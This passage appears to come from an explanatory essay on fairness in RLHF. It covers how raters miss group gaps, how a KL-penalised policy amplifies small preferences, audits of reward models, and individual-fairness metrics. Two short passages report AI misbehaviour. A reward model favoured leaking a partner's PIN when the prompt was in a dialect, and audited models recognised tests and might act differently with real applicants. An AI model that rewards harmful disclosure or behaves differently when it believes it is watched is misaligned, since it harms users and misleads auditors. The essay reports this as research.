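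Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, examined where people go wrong when they see cases in sequence. According to Opotow's (1992) summary in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, people could recognise the pay gap whether they saw cases in sequence or aggregate data, but only those who saw aggregate data attributed it to sex discrimination.

People can easily find an innocent explanation for the difference between one man's salary and one woman's, because two people nearly always differ in something besides their sex. Suppose a company pays men $500 a month for each point on a scale of qualifications, but pays women only $400. A woman with 9 points earns $3,600 and a man with 6 points earns $3,000, which looks reasonable because she is better qualified. A woman with 5 points earns $2,000, which also looks reasonable because she is less qualified than he is.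 The better-qualified person earns less only if the woman has more points than the man but fewer than 1.25 times as many. For example, a woman with 7 points would earn $2,800, less than the man with 6, and anyone could see that something was wrong.

In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), Rutte and colleagues showed participants the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of a hypothetical company that underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. Participants easily detected what the paper calls ordinal inequity, in which the better-qualified sex in a department earns less. They found it harder to detect discrimination when the better-qualified sex still earned more, but not by enough. They also judged discrimination against women to be more unfair than discrimination against men.

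Rutte and Messick (1996) ran two further experiments, reported in *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers*, and found that both the amount of information and its format affected judgments of fairness. They suggested that people might fail to take in the pattern or attribute it to the wrong cause. Cordova's results point to the second explanation.

All these participants saw at least two people. A rater who compares two letters about the same applicant can't detect even ordinal inequity.

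### Remembering a long series

Raters judge many cases, so they might gradually notice a pattern. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) tested people on a long series of pay decisions. Participants first learned from examples that an employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Once they could predict 18 out of 20 decisions correctly, they saw 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, one at a time, with each employee's name, portrait and scores. The researchers told them about complaints of bias and asked them to flag suspicious decisions. In the first study, the panel wrongly refused raises to 32 women and wrongly gave raises to 32 men, and made no mistakes in the other direction.

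People were good at judging single decisions when they had a rule to apply. Jakob and colleagues measured this with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence of bias that people perceive in wrong decisions and in right ones. Given participants' slight reluctance to flag anything, the average d′ of 1.66 implies that a typical participant flagged about 75% of the wrong decisions and 16% of the right ones, even though all the cases were fairly close calls. This supports the view that judging single outputs is enough, provided raters have an agreed standard of merit.

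Participants were more likely to suspect a refusal than a raise, whether or not the decision was wrong. The size of this effect implies that they caught about 83% of wrongful refusals but only about 66% of undeserved raises. Raters may therefore be more likely to miss a gap between groups when it comes from undeserved favours than from undeserved rejections.

In later studies, the researchers reversed the panel's bias or replaced the pay decisions with placements of trainees in two equally desirable departments. The placement version kept the same lopsided pattern. The panel sent 32 women to the wrong one of the two departments but never made the opposite mistake with a woman, and the reverse was true for men. Afterwards, participants rated how often each kind of mistake had happened, from 0 ("never") to 6 ("always"):

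| Decisions | Women: mistake made 32 times | Women: mistake never made | Men: mistake made 32 times | Men: mistake never made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay raises, favouring men | 3.54 | 2.20 | 3.58 | 2.31 |
| Pay raises, favouring women | 3.08 | 2.71 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Department placements | 2.95 | 2.94 | 2.84 | 2.83 |

Participants judged individual placements even more accurately than pay raises, with an average d′ of 2.18. Yet they rated mistakes that had happened 32 times as barely more frequent than ones that had never happened. They noticed the pattern in pay raises best when it matched the familiar idea that employers underpay women. Jakob and colleagues suggest that such expectations direct attention to particular patterns. If so, raters will be worst at noticing kinds of discrimination they haven't been warned about.

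### How many letters it takes

Even a rater who remembered every letter and counted carefully would need to see many of them. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For recommendation rates of 60% and 48%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4896 / 0.0144, or about 267 letters per group. Using all 1,000 letters would give about a 97% chance of detecting the gap. Someone who read only ten letters from each group would find group B doing at least as well as group A more than a third of the time.

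Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of letters the rater needs to read. Distinguishing 60% from 54% would take about 1,065 letters per group. Concentrating on open files would help, since the model might treat the clear cases correctly. If the model recommends 60% of group A's open files and 36% of group B's, 65 open files per group are enough, but someone first has to identify which files are open.

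The same figures apply when the rater is a model. A model could count recommendations without error if it received all the letters, but it can't count them from one applicant's file and two drafts.

### Choosing one person or several

*The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in experiments, people chose less diverse groups when each person made one choice than when one person made several choices together. This is called the isolated choice effect.

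In Study 1, 500 participants imagined hiring for a technology company. Some filled one job and others filled five. Each job had three candidates, who were the same for both groups. Four of the jobs had one female candidate and the fifth had none, which helped to hide the purpose of the study. Participants who filled one job chose a woman 7.4% of the time, while those who filled five chose women for 18.0% of the jobs. Choosing at random would have given about 27%.

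Study 2 controlled for the quality of the choices in a different way. The 598 participants mentally ranked 25 well-known authors, eight of them women, for a high school English course. Some reported their top five. Others reported only the author at one rank in their top five, which the researchers had picked at random. If both groups had ranked the authors in the same way, women would have made up about the same share of each group's choices, but they made up 24.0% of single choices and 29.5% of sets. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

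The effect also appeared when the choices had real consequences. In Study 4A, participants hired graduate students for a business competition and earned a bonus if their team won. In Study 4B, participants' recommendations helped decide which speakers to invite to an academic conference.

| Study | Women chosen in single decisions | Women chosen in sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1: technology jobs | 7.4% | 18.0% |
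| 2: authors for a course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| 3A: technology jobs | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| 3B: technology jobs | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| 3B: same jobs, "The company strongly values diversity" | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| 4A: leader of a competition team | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| 4B: conference speakers | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Chang and colleagues argue that people making a single choice think less about diversity, because one person can't be diverse. In Study 3A, they asked participants how much they had considered the team's diversity. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.32 among people who made a single choice and 4.03 among those who chose a set. Controlling for these answers reduced the effect from about 6 percentage points to 2. People's reports of what influenced them may be unreliable, so in Study 3B the researchers manipulated participants' attention directly, and found that one sentence about the company's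 values eliminated the effect.

The online supplement to *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* rules out tiredness as an explanation. When people who filled one job also made four unrelated choices, such as picking a pen, they still hired women less often than people who filled all five jobs (11.7% versus 21.1%). In another supplementary study, participants read what percentage of the company's employees were women. Those who read 48% chose women in 15.7% of single decisions and 30.5% of decisions in sets. For those who read 19%, the rates were 33.3% and 29.2%, which do not differ significantly. A single number about the group therefore changed how people made isolated decisions, and a running count of recommendations might do the same for raters.

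Luo, Zhou and Song (2022), in *The isolated choice effect*, extended the work to race in eight experiments. Their abstract gives 2,792 participants, but the eight experiments' totals add up to 2,972. In one hiring experiment, participants chose the black candidate in 14.8% of single decisions and 25.9% of decisions in sets. In another, the same people made three choices, either all at once or three days apart. They chose black applicants 45.1% of the time when choosing all at once and 31% when choosing separately. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because the paper's regression tables imply larger differences than these percentages do.

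Neither set of experiments tested whether people detect unfairness. In Study 1 by Chang and colleagues, the woman always had a moderate amount of experience, so an employer who simply hired the most experienced person would never have chosen her. Choosing her more often made the group more diverse, but that doesn't prove the decisions became fairer. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes so that most were women, people choosing in sets picked men more often than people choosing one at a time (9.4% against 3.2%). In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments on dismissals, participants dismissed the black employee in 10.3% of single decisions and 21.8% of decisions in sets. Seeing several decisions together made people spread both jobs and dismissals more evenly, without making them more protective of black workers.

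### Two candidates or two drafts

Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman found evidence that comparisons can make judgments fairer. People showed less gender bias when they evaluated candidates side by side (joint evaluation) than when they evaluated each one separately. In separate evaluation, they relied more on stereotypes about which sex was better at a task and less on how well each candidate had performed.

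This finding supports asking raters to compare how a model treats different people, which RLHF usually doesn't do. RLHF raters nearly always compare two outputs, but these are usually two drafts about one person, whereas Bohnet and colleagues' participants compared two people. The rater therefore evaluates the drafts jointly but the applicant separately. If the rater assumes that women are bad at engineering, they see no other engineer's record that could challenge that assumption.

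Joint evaluation also has limits. Crosby's students compared a man with a woman and still missed the pay gap, though their task was different because they had to detect bias in someone else's decisions and the employees' qualifications varied. Comparing two people works best when both have clear records on the same scale, and it doesn't reveal group rates. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, every participant chose among several candidates side by side, and the isolated choice effect still appeared.

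### What pooling raters can recover

RLHF can often detect a tendency too faint for any single rater to see, because the reward model learns from thousands of raters at once. Suppose only one rater in 20 recognises that a polite phrase in one draft is demeaning, and the other 19 choose at random. Raters will then prefer the better draft 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. About 3,100 comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing that preference from random choice. If the same phrase appears in letters about many applicants, the reward model can combine those comparisons and learn from a few perceptive raters what most raters miss.

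Pooling judgments reveals unwanted biases just as well. If raters choose the cautious draft 55% of the time for group B and 45% for group A, about 389 comparisons per group will usually reveal the difference. Detecting a difference between 51% and 49% would take about 9,800 per group. A reward model might learn a bias that small, even though no rater could notice it in their own choices.

Pooling also doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. In one of their studies, Jakob and colleagues divided the panel's mistakes equally between men and women. Participants then rated the panel's gender bias from 0 to 4, where 2 meant no bias and higher numbers meant bias against women. The average of 487 ratings was 2.24, more than six standard errors above the correct answer, so adding participants would have reduced the standard error without correcting the average.

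Pooling fails when the labels do not depend on the unfairness. Suppose raters see only open files and choose the recommendation half the time for both groups, whatever the model's recommendation rates are. Each label is then as likely under a gap of 12 points as under a gap of zero, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. These ratios multiply across independent comparisons, so the ratio for a million labels is also 1, and the labels give no evidence about the gap.

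The drafts contain evidence of a gap between groups. Suppose the model writes two independent drafts about each applicant, and each draft has a 60% chance of recommending an applicant from group A and a 48% chance of recommending one from group B. Both drafts will then recommend the applicant in 36% of comparisons for group A and 23% for group B. But the reward model learns only which draft the rater preferred. When both drafts recommend the applicant, the rater's choice can show which is better written, but not whether the model should have recommended that person. A developer could find the gap by counting the recommendations in the drafts, without asking raters.

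## What training on single-output preferences does to groups

When a reward model has learned that raters choose one kind of output 55% of the time, training may produce a policy that writes that kind far more than 55% of the time. The size of the increase depends on the reference model and on β, the weight of the KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

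Σᵧ π(y) r(y) − β Σᵧ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π₀ is the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. Add the term λ(Σᵧ π(y) − 1), which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives

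π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The best policy therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by exp(r/β). For any two outputs, Z cancels:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) equals p/(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who choose y₁. So

new odds = old odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

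Developers typically use β values between 0.01 and 0.1 (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*). A β of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If the reference model writes two answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first, the best policy at that value gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

### Stories about doctors

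Suppose people ask a model for stories about a doctor without specifying the doctor's sex, and the reference model makes the doctor a man 80% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all stories with a male doctor get one reward and all stories with a female doctor get another.

If raters choose male and female doctors equally often, the rewards are equal and the trained model still writes about men 80% of the time. Every rater might think 80% is too high, but none of them sees that figure. If raters choose the man 55% of the time, the odds that a doctor is a man become 4 × (0.55/0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 30, so about 97% of the doctors are men.

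| Raters choose the man | Men after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 77% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 49% | 79% | 73% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 51% | 81% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 55% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

For an even split, the raters' preference must cancel the reference model's odds of 4 to 1 in favor of men. With β = 0.1, they must choose the woman with odds of 4^0.1 ≈ 1.15 to 1, or about 53.5% of the time. That figure would be 55.5% if the reference model had written about men 90% of the time instead of 80%, and 50.3% if the rate were still 80% but β were 0.01. Raters know neither the reference model's rate nor β, and no rater's view of fairness would lead them to choose women exactly 53.5% of the time.

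The same arithmetic applies to the job applicants. Suppose the reference model recommends half of each group, and raters choose the recommendation 55% of the time for group A and 45% for group B. With β = 0.1, the best policy recommends 88% of group A and 12% of group B, so a 10-point difference in the raters' choices becomes a 76-point gap between the groups.

Training can also narrow a gap. Suppose the reference model recommends 60% of group A and 48% of group B, as in the original example, and raters choose the recommendation 55% of the time for both groups. The rates rise to 92% and 87%, so the gap falls from 12 points to about 4.5. If the raters instead choose the cautious letter 55% of the time for both groups, the rates fall to 17% and 11%. The gap again shrinks in percentage points, but group A's rate is now about 1.5 times group B's, up from 1.25 times.

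These figures describe the best possible policy. Real training often stops before reaching it, and changing a language model's answer to one prompt also affects its answers to others. The formula shows which way training pushes and how strong the push can be.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for cases where training virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause this, because the policy maximizes reward by always giving the higher-reward answer. With a KL penalty, collapse can also come from the reference model. If the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, multiplying that answer's tiny probability by exp(r/β) may still leave the probability tiny, even if most raters prefer that answer.

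Xiao and colleagues tested how often reference models are this lopsided by having Llama-2-7B, an open language model, write two responses to each prompt and comparing the probabilities it gave them. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences between the two were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so a long text is usually far less probable than a short one. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

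Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward and argues that the penalty only counteracts the loss. The formula supports the second explanation for why small majorities grow, because they grow most when β is small and the penalty is weak. It is also consistent with the earlier proof that a mixture never has a higher expected reward than both of the policies it combines. But the penalty preserves the 80% rate when raters have no preference.

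Slocum and colleagues looked for the effect in Mistral-7B after training it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same best policy as methods that use one. When they asked the model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it often repeated the doctor's name, sex and relationship to the patient. In both printed examples the doctor is a woman called Amelia, so collapse doesn't always favour the group that is more common in the real profession.

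### Matching the raters' shares

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, −ln π(y). Training then maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). Let π*(y) = exp(r(y))/S, where S is the sum of exp(r) over all possible outputs. Since r(y) = ln π*(y) + ln S, the objective equals

ln S − KL(π ‖ π*)

The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. For any two outputs, the odds under π* match the odds that raters choose one over the other. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other term has this effect, apart from additions that don't change which policy is best.

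If there were only one possible story about a male doctor and one about a female doctor, and raters chose the man 55% of the time, the policy would write about the man 55% of the time, whatever the reference model did. With many possible stories, the number about each sex also matters. If raters were indifferent but four times as many of the possible stories were about men, men would still make up 80% of the doctors.

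The method can fail in practice because most possible sequences of words are nonsense, which the reward model may not score reliably. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to a small model, OPT-1.3B, the output didn't read like human text. They therefore applied the new term only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. This brought the trained models closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the remaining divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the reference model still determines which responses the matching covers.

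Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give variety its own weight, α. The KL penalty both discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model and rewards variety, and standard training gives both parts the weight β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a 55% preference for men would lead to 58% men in the doctor example, compared with 97% under standard training. In their experiments, intermediate values of α worked better than α = 1. They suggest that some disagreement between raters is random error, which a model shouldn't reproduce.

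Matching the raters' shares still doesn't make a model fair. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that matching comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, and that group fairness is a separate concept. If 80% of raters choose the male doctor out of habit, a matching policy writes about men 80% of the time. In the applicant example, it would recommend 55% of group A and 45% of group B. This 10-point gap is much smaller than 76 points, but it reproduces the raters' bias exactly.

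The share of raters who choose an output is also different from the share of outputs they want to be like it. Suppose all the raters want half of the doctors in the model's outputs to be women. If they suspect that the model writes about too many men, they may all choose the woman in every comparison, and a matching policy will then write almost entirely about women.

### Rewards for images

Image generators provide some of the clearest evidence that reward models in use push outputs towards particular groups. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six scoring models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from people's judgments of images. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image fits its description, and the sixth rates an image's beauty without using the description.

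The generators in the study turn random noise and a written prompt into an image. The researchers first searched for noise that, with a neutral prompt such as "A photo of a doctor", would produce a person from a chosen group, for example an Asian woman. Leaving the generators unchanged, they then adjusted the noise in small steps to raise the image's score, and used a classifier to check whether the person's apparent race or sex had changed.

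After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Among all images of people who were not White, 76.1% changed to White with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Images of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, images of people who weren't White mostly kept their original classification, so adjusting the noise doesn't by itself turn people White.

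The scores help explain the change. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race and sex. HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest average rank and Asian people the lowest, even when the description was negative, such as "dishonest". For occupations, the models tended to give higher scores to whichever sex mostly does the job. Men also scored higher in many mainly female occupations, but the researchers found no corresponding advantage for women in mainly male ones.

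Optimising with PickScore also changed how the images portrayed people. On average, the share that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

This experiment optimised single images and didn't retrain the generators. It shows which way optimising for the scores changes images, but not how many White people a generator would draw after training on those scores. The race classifier and HPS were both built on CLIP, so optimisation might have changed some of the classifier's labels without a human viewer seeing a comparable change in the image.

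### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a bias from raters to reward models and then to retrained generators. They analysed answers from 47 people, who ranked sets of four faces and later rated how attractive each face was. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs largely ruled out differences in image quality as an explanation, and participants still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive.

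Both groups of participants favoured attractive faces, but the bias was stronger among those told to rank the images by "aesthetic preference" than among those told to rank them by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.028). The sample was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial traits, one at a time, and measured how each edit affected the scores of five reward models trained on human preferences. Attractiveness was the trait most strongly correlated with the score in four of them, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its developers had told raters to judge an image's fit to its description, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and their instructions emphasized taste less than those for the other models. This pattern fits the result of the ranking experiment, although the five models also differ in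 other ways.

Finally, the researchers retrained two image generators, one with HPSv2.1 as the reward and the other with PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces became more attractive, according to a separate model, and noticeably younger and more female. The people in the ranking experiment had judged quality or beauty, not how many old people or men a generator should draw. A preference that can seem harmless when comparing two faces changes who appears in the pictures when it shapes everything a generator draws.

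The direction of the shift depends on the reward and the setting. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising with ImageReward turned more than 39% of images of women into images that the classifier labelled male, whereas the retrained generators shifted in the opposite direction.

### Audits of text rewards

The most sweeping result for text comes from Song and colleagues, though the groups they compared are academic fields, such as physics, economics and quantitative biology. They tested eight leading reward models on eight fields and found that, in every model, the average reward differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs of fields. For each field, they took 2,000 papers, wrote prompts asking for an abstract to match each title, and had the models score the paper's own abstract as the response. They reasoned that experts had written all the abstracts, so a fair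 model should give every field the same average reward.

The abstracts may still differ in style or clarity, and the test can't separate those differences from bias. Comparing rewards across prompts is also a problem, because comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, which disappears from the best policy when Z rescales the probabilities. A reward model could therefore add 2 points to the score of every possible physics abstract, and none to economics abstracts, without affecting what the trained model writes in either field.

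*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) avoids the first problem by scoring an identical response under two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. The reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, systematically gave the response a higher score when the prompt included "white" or "male". If that bonus is the same for every response to a prompt, it too disappears in training. The reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt, which matters more here because it encourages the policy to answer differently when the demographic detail changes.

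Comparing different answers to the same question is more relevant to training. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, had language models answer controversial questions as if they belonged to various groups, and scored the answers. Non-religious perspectives averaged a reward of −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christian, −7.08 for Muslim and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.75, as between the non-religious and Muslim averages, would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 1,800. However, language models wrote the answers, so the scores may reflect how well they imitated each group, or which stereotypes they used.

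Li and colleagues also compared nine reward models with the choices of participants in a survey of more than 1,500 people. The models agreed with some religious groups more often than others, by 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. The largest difference between the sexes was under 6 points. These gaps concern fairness to the people whose preferences the models are supposed to represent, not to the people the outputs describe.

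### Dialect

Changing a text's dialect changes a clue to the speaker's group while keeping the meaning nearly the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, into African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They then checked how often 17 reward models still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one model correctly scored a refusal highest, but when the prompt was in AAL, it scored a reply containing a PIN highest.

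All 17 models also scored mainstream English responses higher than the AAL translations, even when the prompt was in AAL. Training on these scores would discourage a model from replying to AAL speakers in their dialect. Some users may not mind. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy than one using standard English. But the raters whose choices trained these reward models probably weren't deciding which dialect a chatbot should use.

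The evidence from human writing is less consistent. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, alongside mainstream versions written by people. Nine models scored the AAL versions higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and were unlike typical chatbot replies, so they are a weaker test of what happens in training. The rule-based translations are a better test in that respect, but AAL-speaking reviewers had rated texts from one of the translation tools as only moderately natural.

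Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also reports mixed results. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAL higher than words found only in standard English. But in complete reasoning problems, they penalised dialect to a degree that depended on the task and the model.

Bias can also enter earlier, when a language model replaces the human rater. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets for traits on a five-point scale, and tweets in AAL more often received low scores for positive traits. The bias was stronger when the models compared two dialects directly. By contrast, people in the hiring experiments by Bohnet and colleagues showed less gender bias when they compared candidates, so a remedy that works for human raters may fail with models.

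A biased reward doesn't necessarily lead to biased decisions in a finished model, which has usually had other training too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. The method did detect disparities that they had planted. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured.

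The models nearly always identified the more transparent audits as tests, so they might behave differently with real applicants. Realistic detail may also change their behaviour, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's résumé experiments.

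## Asking people to compare how two persons are treated

RLHF raters usually compare two letters about the same applicant. Developers could instead show a rater two applicants' files, with one letter about each, and ask whether the model treated the two people consistently. If the files are equally mixed but only the applicant from group A gets a recommendation, the rater has evidence of inconsistent treatment that neither letter provides alone. Whether such judgments can also close a gap between groups depends on which applicants the raters consider alike.

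### From pairs of people to groups

The definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues turns judgments about pairs into a limit on the group gap. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a Lipschitz condition:

D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b) for every two people a and b

As before, d(a, b) is the distance between the two people, and M(a) gives person a's chances of each outcome. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's chances of each outcome. When the only outcomes are a recommendation and a cautious letter, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a recommendation.

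Now pair each of the 500 applicants in group A with a different applicant in group B. Within a pair, the chances of a recommendation can differ by no more than the distance between the two people. The average chances of the two groups can therefore differ by no more than the average distance across the 500 pairs. Some pairings give a lower average than others, and the lowest possible average is the earthmover distance between the groups. The name comes from the problem of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. Dwork and colleagues prove that

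expected group gap ≤ earthmover distance between the groups

They also prove that some rule satisfying the condition produces a gap equal to the limit if no two people are more than 1 apart and d obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality means that going from a to b by way of c is never shorter than going directly.

If the earthmover distance is 0.12, the condition permits a gap of up to 12 points, so a model could give group A a 60% chance of a recommendation and group B a 48% chance without violating individual fairness. Every pair might be 0.12 apart, or 380 pairs might be identical and the other 120 might be 0.5 apart. In the second case, the whole gap could come from 120 people in group B, each with a chance 50 points lower than their counterpart's.

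If the distance between the groups is zero, the expected gap must also be zero. The distance is zero when both groups contain the same mix of people, even if not everyone in group A resembles everyone in group B. Judgments about pairs therefore guarantee parity only when the raters regard the groups as alike overall. The 1,000 applicants are equally qualified, but a rater who gives slightly less credit for a degree from the colleges that group B attends will see a distance between the groups, and the condition will then allow a gap.

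Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the groups are far apart. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and credit scores divide everyone into two distant clusters. Nine-tenths of the minority have low scores, compared with a tenth of the majority. If the clusters are 1 apart, the earthmover distance is 0.8 and the condition allows a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups. A hostile lender could show an insulting advertisement to everyone with a low score, driving away most of the minority but keeping most of the majority. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose requiring parity directly and applying the Lipschitz condition only within each group, while treating similar people in different groups as similarly as possible. One argument for this is that the distances may not reflect potential that people never had the chance to develop.

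Small differences can also add up. If raters accept a 4-point difference between each person and the next most similar one, three such steps allow a 12-point difference. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) represents these judgments as a network and shows that two people's scores may differ by as much as the total along the shortest path between them. If no path connects two people, the judgments don't limit how far apart their scores can be. Raters who compared people only within their own community could therefore approve a system that gave everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a 1. To judge that difference, they would need to see pairs of people from different communities.

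### Learning the distances

Someone still has to supply the distance between each pair of people, and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. Few people could say whether two applicants are 0.12 or 0.15 apart. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) replaces most questions about exact distances with easier ones for a fair-minded judge, whom the paper calls an arbiter.

The method starts with one reference applicant. The arbiter answers questions such as "Is the reference applicant more like Ann or like Bob?", and a computer uses the answers to sort everyone by their closeness to the reference. For 1,000 people this takes roughly 10,000 questions. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the computer splits the list in half, and the arbiter does the same for the ends of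 each half. Otherwise, everyone in that part of the list gets the lower number. For a fixed tolerance, the number of numerical questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from the reference. If Ann is 0.30 from the reference and Bob is 0.42, the estimate is 0.12. By the triangle inequality, the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than the tolerance. But it can be far too low, because two people who are both 0.30 from the reference might be identical or 0.60 apart. To reduce this error, Ilvento repeats the process with several references and keeps the highest estimate for each pair. Underestimates are safe for individual fairness because they only make the condition stricter, and they also lower the limit on the group gap.

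The main version of the method assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, answers consistently and never changes her mind. A second version allows limited errors and lets her call a comparison too close to decide. Real raters may be less reliable than either version assumes, since people who judge the same pair of AI responses twice often change their minds.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, avoid numbers altogether. They ask only whether two people are equally deserving, and link those who are in a "fairness graph". Training then looks for a new description of each person, a short list of numbers z, that minimises

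(1 − γ) · Σ w(a, b) |z(a) − z(b)|² + γ · Σ f(a, b) |z(a) − z(b)|²

The weight w(a, b) is high when two people have similar data, and f(a, b) is 1 when a judge has linked them and 0 otherwise. A larger γ gives the judgments more influence. Any ordinary prediction method can then use the new descriptions, and judges don't need to assess new applicants.

Some people are hard to compare directly, such as researchers in different fields. Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. For such cases, Lahoti and colleagues propose ranking people within each group and linking those at the same level, such as the top tenth of each. But this assumes that equal shares of both groups are equally deserving. If linked people must have equal chances, group parity follows from that assumption, whatever the judges think of particular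 individuals. In a test with invented university applicants, the method produced nearly equal acceptance rates for two groups. The researchers had designed the groups to be equally able and used a statistical model in place of a human judge.

### What people said about defendants

Several studies have asked people to judge defendants in the data behind the COMPAS dispute. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) designed a question about how two people should be treated, with four possible answers: both must get the same treatment, the first must do at least as well as the second, the second must do at least as well as the first, or there is no constraint. Like the Lipschitz condition, the answers limit people's chances, not their actual results.

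Their experiment used a simpler question. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with each person's age, sex, race and criminal record, and said whether a program predicting reoffending should treat the two equally. In total, they answered yes for 1,432 pairs. For each student, the researchers then trained the most accurate predictor they could that gave similar predictions for the two people in each pair the student had said yes to.

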